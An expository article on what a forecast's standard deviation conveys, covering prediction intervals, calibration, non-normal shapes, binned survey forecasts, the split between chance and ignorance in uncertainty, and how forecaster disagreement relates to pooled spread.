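# The standard deviation of a forecast: what it says about uncertainty, and when a low one is justified

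## What the standard deviation of a forecast measures

A forecast of a quantity, such as next year's inflation or tomorrow's temperature, can be a single number (a point forecast), a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome (a prediction interval), or a set of probabilities for all the possible values (a predictive distribution). The first two can be calculated from a predictive distribution. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how wide that distribution is. A small one means that the forecaster has put most of the probability near one value rather than spreading it over a broad range.

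The mean of a forecast, μ, is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, σ² = E[(X − μ)²], where X is the unknown outcome and E stands for the probability-weighted average. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. Taking the root returns the measure to the units of the outcome, so a forecast of inflation in per cent has a standard deviation in percentage points. For that reason, *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, charts economists' uncertainty in standard deviations rather than variances.

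Two forecasters make the same point forecast of 100 units for a shop's sales next week. Both use a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve), but forecaster A's standard deviation is 5 units and forecaster B's is 20. A therefore gives a 2% chance that sales will exceed 110 units, while B gives a 31% chance.

That difference matters to anyone acting on the forecast. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. A missed sale loses $1.40 and an unsold bagel loses 10 cents, so the baker does best to bake enough to meet all demand on about 93% of days (1.40/1.50). That means baking roughly 107 bagels if the baker trusts A and roughly 130 if the baker trusts B.

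### From an interval to a standard deviation and back

In a normal distribution, the probability of falling within a given number of standard deviations σ of the mean μ is always the same. A prediction interval therefore runs from μ − kσ to μ + kσ, where k depends only on the probability the interval should cover. For 90%, k is 1.645, so the interval is 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations wide.

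| Probability | k | Width in standard deviations | A's interval | B's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.35 | 96.6 to 103.4 | 86.5 to 113.5 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 2.56 | 93.6 to 106.4 | 74.4 to 125.6 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 3.29 | 91.8 to 108.2 | 67.1 to 132.9 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 3.92 | 90.2 to 109.8 | 60.8 to 139.2 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 5.15 | 87.1 to 112.9 | 48.5 to 151.5 |

The standard deviation is the width of the interval divided by the number in the third column. A forecast with a 90% interval of 80 to 120 has a standard deviation of 40/3.29, or about 12. If the same range is an 80% interval, the standard deviation is nearly 16, and if it is a 99% interval, it is under 8. Readers can't calculate a standard deviation from a range with no probability attached, such as "somewhere between 80 and 120".

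Medical statistics uses the same divisors for a different purpose. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, tells its reviewers to divide the width of a 90% confidence interval by 3.29 to get a standard error. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, whereas a prediction interval also includes the variation in individual outcomes, which more data doesn't remove. Suppose the shop has 400 weeks of records and its weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the average is 20/√400 = 1, so the shop knows its average to within about 2 units, but next week's sales could still be 39 units away from it. Reporting the first figure as the second, a mix-up Cochrane calls "particularly misleading", would understate the uncertainty about next week's sales by a factor of about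 twenty.

Forecasters often estimate σ from their own past errors. In the textbook chapter's example, a method's errors have had a standard deviation of 20, so a new point forecast of 500 gets a 95% interval of 460.8 to 539.2. But a method that is always exactly 8 units too low has errors with a standard deviation of zero, even though every forecast is wrong. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that the usual formula effectively assumes the point forecast is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

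A forecast's standard deviation also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A textbook section that shares Chatfield's title, *Prediction intervals*, forecasts the Dow Jones share index by repeating its last value, 3830. One step ahead, the standard deviation is 22 and the 95% interval is 3787 to 3873. For this method, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the interval ten steps ahead is 3694 to 3966. Chatfield warns against applying the square-root rule to other methods, because it holds only for a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the last.

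### Confident and miscalibrated

A is more confident than B, and nothing that happens next week can change that, because it describes only the forecasts. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster stated match how often things happened, over many forecasts. Syrjänen (2025) makes the same distinction in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, treating concentration as a property of the forecast and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and observations.

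Checking whether a standard deviation of 5 is well calibrated requires comparing many forecasts with outcomes. If A issues such a forecast every week, and sales land within 8.2 units of A's centre about nine weeks in ten, then 5 is about right. If sales land that close only half the time, 5 is too small. If B's 90% intervals catch every outcome for years, 20 is too large, and B is miscalibrated even though its forecasts are more cautious.

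A forecast's standard deviation does not by itself show whether the forecast is well calibrated, even when it is zero. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes the calibration of a forecast with all its probability on a single point as "likely poor". "Likely" is appropriate because that judgment depends on what people already know about how economies behave. A standard deviation of zero is justified when forecasting the number of days in next February, because the calendar already determines the answer.

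A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a forecast's standard deviation was too low. If sales come to 112, A has missed by 2.4 standard deviations, and a calibrated forecaster with a normal distribution misses by at least that much about once in 60 forecasts. The miss is a good reason to check A's record. People use "overconfident" both for a forecast that looks narrow and for a forecaster whose outcomes repeatedly fall outside the stated range, which makes the two easy to confuse.

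### Two peaks and fat tails

The conversions above assume a normal curve. Without that assumption, very different forecasts can have the same centre and standard deviation.

Suppose next week's sales depend on whether a rival across the street closes down, and a third forecaster gives that a 50% chance. The forecaster expects sales of about 119 if the rival closes and about 81 if it stays open, with a standard deviation of 5 in either case. The mean of this two-peaked distribution is 100. Its variance is the variance within each case plus the squared distance from each peak to the mean, 5² + 19.4² ≈ 400, so its standard deviation is 20, the same as B's.

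A fourth forecaster expects an ordinary week but allows for something very strange. A standard choice for such a forecast is Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom control how fat the tails are. With three degrees of freedom and suitable scaling, this forecast also has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| | Normal (B) | Two-peaked | Fat-tailed |
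|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 90 to 110 | 38% | 3% | 55% |
| Probability of 80 to 120 | 68% | 55% | 82% |
| Central 90% interval | 67 to 133 | 74 to 126 | 73 to 127 |
| Chance of missing 100 by more than 80 | 1 in 16,000 | practically nil | 1 in 160 |

The forecaster with the two-peaked forecast thinks sales of about 100, the forecast's mean, are very unlikely. A 90% range that reflects this forecast has two parts, roughly 72 to 89 and 111 to 128. Together they cover about 33 units, half the width of B's 90% range, so this forecaster has ruled out far more than B has, although their standard deviations are the same. Chatfield notes that non-linear models can produce such forecasts, and that a sensible interval may then consist of two or more separate intervals.

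The fat-tailed forecaster is more certain than B about the middle of the range and much less certain about the extremes. Their standard deviations are equal because squaring gives rare, distant values a lot of weight. Dividing the width of the fat-tailed forecaster's 90% interval by 3.29 gives about 16.5, but the true standard deviation is 20. Chatfield advises checking that the errors look at least roughly normal before using the normal multipliers and, if the tails are too heavy, taking the multiplier from the errors themselves or from a heavier-tailed distribution.

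Even with no assumption about a distribution's shape, the standard deviation limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, though only loosely. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. For B's figures, the interval from 37 to 163 must therefore hold at least 90% of the probability, and it is nearly twice as wide as the 90% interval for a normal distribution.

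### Quantities that grow

Prices, populations and case counts can't fall below zero, and they tend to change in proportion to their size. Chatfield reports that models fitted to the raw figures of economic series of this kind typically have errors that skew to the right, and that taking logarithms usually makes the errors more symmetric.

Suppose a forecaster expects about 100 cases of a disease next month and could easily be out by a factor of two in either direction. On a log scale, this forecast is a normal distribution centred at log 100 with a standard deviation of log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. Converted back to cases, the 68% interval is 50 to 200 and the 95% interval is 26 to 389. In raw case numbers, the same forecast has a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 100. A reader who assumes a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation will conclude that there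 is a 10% chance of fewer than zero cases.

Converting the ends of the interval back from logs leaves the interval's probability unchanged. Converting the central value back gives 100, which is the median, while the mean is 127. Chatfield says that forecasters rarely correct for this difference.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for using logs in epidemics, where modellers are really trying to predict a growth rate. If 1,000 cases grow by 5% a day, compounded continuously, they reach 2,014 after two weeks. A forecaster who predicted zero growth would be 1,014 cases too low, and one who predicted 10% would be 2,041 too high. The second error is about twice as large in cases, but both forecasters missed the growth rate by five percentage points, so their errors are equal on the log scale.

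There is also a practical reason to measure spread on a log scale. In epidemic forecasting the standard deviation typically rises with the mean, so a spread of 20 cases is large for a village and very small for a country. If the standard deviation rises in strict proportion to the mean, the standard deviation of the logarithm is roughly σ/μ in both places, and the same figure describes their relative uncertainty. For counts of independent random events (the Poisson distribution), the variance rises in proportion to the mean instead, and taking the square root evens out the spread. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so Bosse and colleagues add one to every count first.

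### Yes-or-no events

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the standard deviation adds no information beyond the probability. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it happens. The mean of X is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of X² is also p. The variance is the mean of X² minus the square of the mean of X, which is p − p² = p(1 − p), so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

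For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and falls to 0.3 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. Two forecasts of a quantity can have the same centre and different spreads, but two forecasters who both give an event a 90% chance must have the same standard deviation. When someone says "90%, give or take 5", the 5 describes how firmly they hold the 90%, not the standard deviation of the event.

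### Other measures, and forecasts in bins

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which contains the middle half of the probability. For a normal distribution it is about 1.35 standard deviations, so A's is 6.7 and B's is 27. Extreme values hardly affect it. Cochrane warns that for skewed distributions, neither measure can be calculated from the other.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, depends only on how unevenly the forecaster has distributed the probability, not on how far apart the outcomes are. Syrjänen gives an example with four possible outcomes, numbered 0 to 3. One forecast gives them probabilities of 24%, 24%, 28% and 24%. Another puts 16% on outcome 0 and 84% on outcome 3. Both have a variance of about 1.2, but the first has an entropy of 1.997 bits, almost the maximum of 2, and the second 0.634 bits. By entropy the second forecast is much less uncertain,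 which seems right. But a forecast split evenly between outcomes 2 and 3 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 0 and 3, and these are not equally uncertain for a shop deciding how much to stock. Syrjänen proposes a further measure that also disregards distance, and treats such measures as a complement to the variance.

The choice of measure matters most in economic surveys, where respondents assign probabilities to bins, such as inflation of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. As *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) notes of household inflation surveys, the answers determine the cumulative distribution only at the edges of the bins. The analyst has to choose its shape between them.

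A respondent might put 25% on inflation of 1% to 2%, 50% on 2% to 3% and 25% on 3% to 4%. The standard deviation of this forecast depends on the method used to calculate it. If all the probability sits at the midpoints of the bins, it is 0.71 percentage points. If the probability is spread evenly across each bin, it is 0.76. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, use midpoints and then subtract a standard correction from the variance, one twelfth of the squared bin width, which gives 0.65. For someone who puts everything in one bin, the corrected variance is negative. Clements and colleagues set negative values to zero, which treats that person as certain of the exact inflation rate.

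The outermost bins are a bigger problem because they have no outer edge. Clements and colleagues follow the usual practice, which they call ad hoc, of treating these bins as twice as wide as the others. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, so many respondents to the European Central Bank's survey put a high probability on the lowest bin for economic growth that Clements and colleagues excluded that survey. The interquartile range is safer here because an open bin affects it only when the bin holds more than a quarter of the probability.

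Another measure of a forecast's uncertainty needs no bin midpoints. It is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the bin edges, where P is the probability that the outcome falls below the edge. Each term is the variance of a yes-or-no event. This measure also depends on the bins. If a forecast puts 45% in one bin and 55% in the next, the measure is 0.2475, but it drops to zero if the survey merges the two bins. This is a problem for the American survey, which halved the width of its inflation bins in 2014.

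Many analysts instead fit a smooth curve to the bins, often a beta distribution, and take its standard deviation. Liberty Street Economics compared this with a more flexible method and found that the choice greatly affects whether forecasters look overconfident, especially at long horizons. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which measures uncertainty in the European survey by entropy, calls such conventions "part of the measure and not a detail of implementation".

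## Whether the spread reflects ignorance or chance

A forecaster can be unsure of an outcome because the process behind it is random, or because the forecaster doesn't know enough about that process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers, "head" and "tail". One is how a coin will land. The other is what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary settles the second question and is no help with the first. (It means head.)

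Aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, is the variation in the outcome that would remain if the forecaster fully knew the process producing it. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, comes from not knowing that process or its parameters (the numbers that describe it, such as a coin's probability of heads or a shop's long-run average sales). More information could reduce epistemic uncertainty.

The spread of most forecasts reflects both ignorance and chance. An engineer designing a building to withstand wind can't know how hard it will blow on a given day, and has to estimate the wind's long-run statistics from limited records. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* compares this to "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

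The standard deviation of a predictive distribution combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the distinction may be irrelevant to a person who has to decide at once. It matters to someone who can wait, decline to decide or pay for more data.

### How chance and ignorance add up

Suppose the outcome Y depends on a parameter θ that the forecaster doesn't know exactly, such as the shop's long-run average. For any particular θ, Y has a mean m(θ) and a variance v(θ). The centre of the forecast, μ, is the average of m(θ) over the values that θ might take. The distance from the outcome to the centre then has two parts:

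Y − μ = (Y − m(θ)) + (m(θ) − μ)

Squaring both sides gives

(Y − μ)² = (Y − m(θ))² + (m(θ) − μ)² + 2(Y − m(θ))(m(θ) − μ)

Now hold θ fixed and average over the outcomes it allows. The first term on the right becomes v(θ), the second stays as it is, and the last becomes zero, because Y equals m(θ) on average. Averaging over θ as well gives the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[v(θ)] + Var(m(θ))

If a forecast has mean m(θ) and variance v(θ) given parameters θ, its total variance is E[v(θ)] + Var(m(θ)). Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, label the first term aleatoric (due to chance) and the second epistemic (due to ignorance). The same formula gives the variance of a forecast that pools several people's distributions, if θ stands for the forecaster instead of the parameters.

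Forecaster A expects sales of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. That 5 could combine week-to-week variation in the shop's sales, with a standard deviation of 3, and A's uncertainty about the long-run average, with a standard deviation of 4, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. It could also combine weekly variation of 4.9 with uncertainty about the average of 1, because √(4.9² + 1²) ≈ 5. If both sources are normal, the two predictive distributions are practically identical, so a reader can't tell how much of the spread comes from each source, even from the full distribution.

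Because the sources combine by adding their variances, not their standard deviations, the smaller source contributes very little. Learning the shop's true average would cut A's standard deviation from 5 to 3 in the first case, but only to 4.9 in the second. Market research might be worth paying for in the first case but would be a waste of money in the second.

The epistemic term measures only ignorance about the mean. Suppose a shop's weekly sales follow either a normal curve or a two-peaked curve, both with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Because the means are equal, Var(m(θ)) is zero and the formula attributes the whole variance of 400 to chance, although a few months of sales would probably show which curve was right. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) make this point in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression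 Active Learning* and prefer to split the total entropy into the average entropy given the parameters and the mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning the parameters would reduce the entropy. Mutual information depends on the whole shape of each distribution, so it reflects the difference between one peak and two.

### Ten tosses of a coin

A forecaster knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about a second coin, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely for the second (a uniform prior). The forecast for a single toss of either coin is 50% heads, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

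The two coins give very different forecasts for the number of heads in ten tosses. If p is the probability of heads, that number has a mean of 10p and a variance of 10p(1 − p). For the fair coin the variance is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, all of it from chance. For the unknown coin, p has a mean of 1/2 and p² has a mean of 1/3, so the average of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the variance of p is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Chance contributes 10 × 1/6 = 1.67 and ignorance contributes 10² × 1/12 = 8.33, for a total variance of 10.

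| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of heads in ten tosses | 2.5 | 10 |
| Part due to chance | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Part due to ignorance | 0 | 8.33 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| Probability of exactly five heads | 25% | 9% |
| Probability of ten heads | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

With the unknown coin, ignorance accounts for a third of the variance on one toss and five-sixths over ten. The variance due to chance grows in proportion to the number of tosses, because lucky and unlucky tosses partly cancel out. The variance due to ignorance grows with the square of the number of tosses, because the same unknown bias affects every toss.

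Joint forecasts, which cover several outcomes together, can differ even when the separate forecasts for each outcome are the same. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two forecasters who both give tails a probability of 1/3 on a single toss. One is sure that the coin lands tails a third of the time. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. The first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1 in 3.

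*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to image recognition. Suppose a neural network gives two labels an equal chance of being right for a picture, and must then predict which label each of two people would choose. The picture is ambiguous if learning the first person's label leaves the second at 50:50, whereas the network was merely short of data if the first label makes the second certain. The paper proposes a small add-on network called an epinet. Adding one to a standard image classifier hardly changed the quality of its separate predictions, but made its joint predictions better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. A score that counts one outcome at a time would have shown almost none of that improvement.

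### How a forecast responds to new information

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that watching earlier tosses of a fair coin can't improve on a 50% forecast for the next one. With the unknown coin, a single head raises the probability of another from 50% to 67%, and ten heads in a row raise it to 92%. Further tosses help less and less, because the error in an estimate of the coin's bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. Going from 10 tosses to 1,000 reduces the error tenfold, but the next 1,000 reduce it by a factor of only 1.4.

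The variance of the forecast for the next toss starts at 0.25 for both coins. It stays there for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin it falls on average to 0.222 after one toss, 0.181 after ten and 0.168 after a hundred, approaching the 0.167 that is due to chance.

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) use this effect on language models, whose parameters for a particular task, if they have any, can't be observed. They add invented questions to the prompt, with answers drawn from the model's own predictions, and measure how uncertain the model remains about the question of interest. The remaining uncertainty is an upper limit on the part due to chance, and subtracting it from the total gives a lower limit on the part due to ignorance. These are only limits because some ignorance can remain, as it does in the 0.181 left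 after the coin's ten imaginary tosses. The method also requires the model to predict as a consistent statistician would, regardless of the order of the examples. Language models don't naturally do this, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples and average the results.

The same two tests, new information and joint outcomes, distinguish the two versions of A's forecast. The figures below hold if the distributions are normal and the long-run average doesn't change.

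| | Chance 3, ignorance 4 | Chance 4.9, ignorance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for next week | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Centre after one week with sales of 110 | 106.4 | 100.4 |
| Standard deviation after that week | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of a year's total, forecast at the start | 209 | 63 |

If A treats the 52 weeks as independent, A will calculate a standard deviation of 5 × √52 ≈ 36 for the year's total, which is much too low in both cases.

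More information also helps only if it is the right kind. In an example adapted from Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a forecaster must predict a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but can only toss a different coin, which is fair. Tossing the fair coin never helps, although a single toss of the other coin would show which kind it is. Measured by mutual information, all of this uncertainty is ignorance. But many researchers define ignorance as the part that more data of the same kind would remove, and by that definition none of it is. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data the forecaster can gather.

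If only one toss in a hundred is of the right coin, the forecaster needs roughly a hundred times as many tosses to learn as much. Similarly, when a shop opens a branch in another town, another year of records from the first shop will do little to narrow the forecast for the branch.

### What it costs to leave ignorance out

Forecasters can easily leave out their ignorance by accident if they treat their estimate of the shop's average as exact and report only the variation around it. If the standard deviation from chance is 3 and the standard deviation from ignorance is 4, they report 3 when the total is 5.

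The stated 90% interval then extends 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 units on either side of the centre. That is 0.99 of the true standard deviation, so if outcomes are normally distributed, the interval covers about 68% of them instead of 90%. The error is proportionally larger for the 99% interval, which misses about one outcome in eight instead of one in a hundred. If the mix is 4.9 and 1, the same omission barely matters, because the 90% interval still covers 89% of outcomes.

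The 68% is an average over many shops, each with its own unknown mean. For a forecaster who follows a single shop and never revises the forecast, coverage depends on how far the forecast's centre is from that shop's mean. The intervals cover 90% of weeks if the centre is exactly right, 62% if it is 4 units off, and 15% if it is 8 units off, with nearly all the misses on the same side.

Psychologists have run experiments on whether people's stated ranges allow for their own ignorance. The spread of a statistical model's forecast can also leave out ignorance, because a fitted model does not automatically account for possible errors in its estimates.

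### Chance relative to a model

The usual objection is that the line between chance and ignorance depends on who draws it. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The paper concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model.

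In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers who analyse risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if the modeller doesn't. They defend the distinction as useful in practice.

The shop example shows how the line between ignorance and chance can move. In the version where weekly variation has a standard deviation of 4.9 (a variance of 24), forecaster A discovers that sunny weeks average 104 and rainy weeks 96, and that they are equally common. The weather accounts for 4² = 16 of the 24, leaving 8, so what looked like chance was mostly ignorance of the weather. A's standard deviation for next week falls from 5 to 3 with a reliable weather forecast, but without one it stays at 5, even if A now counts the weather's share as ignorance.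 Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with the same structure, in which two groups overlap when a classifier uses one feature of each case and separate cleanly when it uses two.

Haußmann and colleagues accept that the split between ignorance and chance usually depends on the model, but they think physics sets a limit on this. A die roll is predictable given enough microscopic detail, whereas in standard quantum mechanics no model, however detailed, could predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. This limit rarely matters for forecasts of sales or inflation.

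Researchers in machine learning still disagree about how much the objection matters. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, describe one group that finds the two categories too crude to capture what further information would change, and another that blames any failures on particular mathematical frameworks rather than on the distinction itself. Forecasters can still use the distinction if they state which description of the process they have in mind and what further data they could get, but the objection rules out treating it as a fact about the world.

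### Error without randomness

The objection applies, for example, to neural networks that engineers train to imitate slow simulations of airflow around a car or of a crash. The simulation is not random, since the same input always gives the same output. The network still makes errors, and it can learn a variance that describes their size. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) decline to call this variance aleatoric, although it is the aleatoric term in the formula, and treat it as a measure of the mismatch between the network and the simulation.

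*Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, notes a disagreement over how to classify errors that arise because a model is too simple. One school counts them as aleatoric, since no amount of data removes them while the model stays the same. Another counts them as epistemic, since a better model would remove them.

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, tested whether the two variance terms behave as irreducible and reducible uncertainty. They trained neural networks to predict a molecule's energy, and a variance for that energy, from the positions of its atoms. The correct energies come from quantum-chemistry calculations that always give the same answer for the same arrangement, so the true variance due to chance is zero. In an ensemble of ten networks that differed only in their random starting point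 and data order, they used the average of the ten predicted variances as the aleatoric term and the variance of the ten predicted energies as the epistemic term.

The networks trained first on 50,000 energies from a faster method and then on 5,000 from a more accurate one. During the second stage, the aleatoric term became far too small. On unfamiliar molecules and on higher-energy arrangements of familiar ones, it fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error. A standard deviation taken from that term alone would be roughly three to ten times too small. The epistemic term deteriorated much less, so the total was less affected than the aleatoric term.

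Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the predicted variances shrank along with the networks' errors on the training data, so the networks also predicted small variances for new molecules, where their errors hadn't shrunk. Irreducible noise would not shrink with training. However, the worst figures come from the end of the second stage, and the networks selected for the main comparison had stopped after one to three passes through the accurate data.

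In a further experiment, Tolloso and colleagues added 500 of 2,500 new arrangements to the training data, choosing them either at random or by highest aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty. All three uncertainty measures beat random choice. For the networks with both stages of training, whose error had been about 59 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, each measure reduced the error by 2.3 to 2.5 thousandths more than random choice did. If the aleatoric term had measured irreducible noise, there would have been little reason to expect it to identify useful training examples. The experiment covers only one kind of model predicting one property, but in this case the label "aleatoric" was clearly wrong.

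Ten networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake, and the epistemic term will miss it because it measures only how much the networks disagree. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, describe ensemble uncertainty as "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". They trained five networks on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then added pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, to the test images. The epistemic term was not systematically higher for the house numbers.

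Young proves that, under one kind of training, disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while the true ignorance stays the same. Under another, the disagreement is only noise left over from the networks' random starting values, and the engineer sets its scale. Guilhoto and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the rank correlation between estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) often exceeded 0.94 across several modern methods. Estimates that rank cases almost identically can't provide much separate information about chance and ignorance.

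The law of total variance still holds, because it is a theorem about whatever probabilities the forecaster starts with. The difficulty is getting probabilities, from an ensemble or a person, that accurately represent the forecaster's ignorance.

### Uncertainty that error bars leave out

Some analysts would use probability only for chance and describe ignorance by a range of possible values. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) concedes that using probability for both can cause confusion, but argues that analysts can still distinguish the two. For the shop, A could report the weekly variation of 3 and the uncertainty of 4 about the average, as well as the total of 5.

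In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) doubts that numbers of this kind capture much. Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, was responding to the economist Charles Manski, who criticises governments for publishing forecasts without any measure of uncertainty. Manski suggests, for example, that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American bills would cost, could have published the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considered for the American Health Care Act of 2017.

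Recht replies that only a couple of the sources of uncertainty on Manski's long list can go into an error bar. The probability attached to an interval rests on an "unverifiable chain of modeling decisions", such as assuming that the errors are normal or that the future will resemble the past. A second error bar around the first would need another such chain. Recht says a good engineer just multiplies the error bars by two. Recht also doubts that an interval for economic growth would change what a government does, and thinks people would rather know how to recover if the forecast is wrong.

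*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and type of model. The law of total variance averages over the parameter values that the forecaster has thought of, so a possibility that nobody has included adds nothing to the total variance.

The best reply to Recht is that outcomes test the forecast, so nobody has to verify every link in the chain. As Haußmann and colleagues point out, anyone can check whether a new observation falls inside a predicted interval without knowing the true parameters. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 3 when the total is 5, the outcomes for about 32 of 100 shops will fall outside the 90% intervals instead of 10, even if the model is respectable. Alamri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They break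 a forecast's expected loss into parts that include its average spread, the disagreement between possible models, and the distance between the model and reality. A forecaster can calculate the first two from the model alone, but not the third.

Checking past errors also works better than the engineer's rule of doubling the stated standard deviation, because it can show which forecaster needs the correction. Doubling a stated 3 to 6 raises the coverage of the 90% intervals from 68% to 95%, which is much closer to the target. Doubling a stated 4.9 to 9.8 raises it from 89% to 99.9% and makes the intervals nearly twice as wide as they need to be. The baker with the bagels can use a standard deviation directly to make decisions, and Recht allows that probabilities help people decide whether to take an umbrella.

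This reply works for forecasts that people make repeatedly under similar conditions, such as weekly sales or tomorrow's temperature. Recht's argument is much stronger for a single forecast about an unfamiliar situation, with no comparable outcomes to count. Manski's example is one such forecast. The American Health Care Act never became law, so there is no outcome to compare with any percentiles the Congressional Budget Office might have published.

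## Disagreement between forecasters as a substitute for spread

Most forecasters publish only a point forecast, so readers have no stated standard deviation to check. Economists often use disagreement instead, which is the standard deviation of different forecasters' central estimates. Anyone can calculate it from an ordinary survey, but Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, found only a small group of surveys that also collect probabilities.

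In 1994, McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, wrote in the *New England Economic Review* that common sense may be misleading when it suggests that a forecast shared by many experts is safe. Early that year, three surveys of American forecasters had shown the same consensus (the average or typical forecast) and very little dispersion around it.

Disagreement measures how far apart the forecasters' central estimates are, not how wide each forecaster's distribution is. Forecasters A and B both expect sales of 100, so their disagreement is zero, even though B's standard deviation is four times A's.

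### The variance of a pooled forecast

The usual way to combine several predictive distributions is to average their probabilities, which gives a linear pool. With equal weights, this is the same as choosing one of the N forecasters at random and drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. Let forecaster i have centre mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, and let m̄ be the average of the centres. The law of total variance, with forecasters in place of parameters, then gives

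Variance of the pool = (1/N) Σ sᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The variance of an equally weighted pool of forecasts is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the centres, which is the square of the disagreement. A and B have the same centre, so their pool's variance is (25 + 400)/2 + 0 = 212.5, and its standard deviation is 14.6.

Two groups of ten forecasters show how little disagreement alone can reveal.

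| | Everyone agrees and is unsure | Everyone is sure and they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | All at 100 | Five at 80.6, five at 119.4 |
| Each forecaster's standard deviation | 20 | 5 |
| Average individual variance | 400 | 25 |
| Variance of the centres | 0 | 375 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 19.4 |
| Standard deviation of the pool | 20 | 20 |

McNees suggests that forecasts of share prices and exchange rates may resemble the left-hand column, since forecasters can settle on the same number even when they know it is unreliable. The pooled forecast in the right-hand column has the same two peaks as the earlier forecast for a shop whose rival may close, although no individual forecast in the group has two peaks.

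### Agreement from shared information

Forecasters who read the same statistics and use similar models tend to make similar forecasts. Anything they all miss shifts their errors in the same direction, so it doesn't add to their disagreement. Herding, in which a forecaster moves a published number towards the consensus to avoid standing out, also reduces disagreement, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

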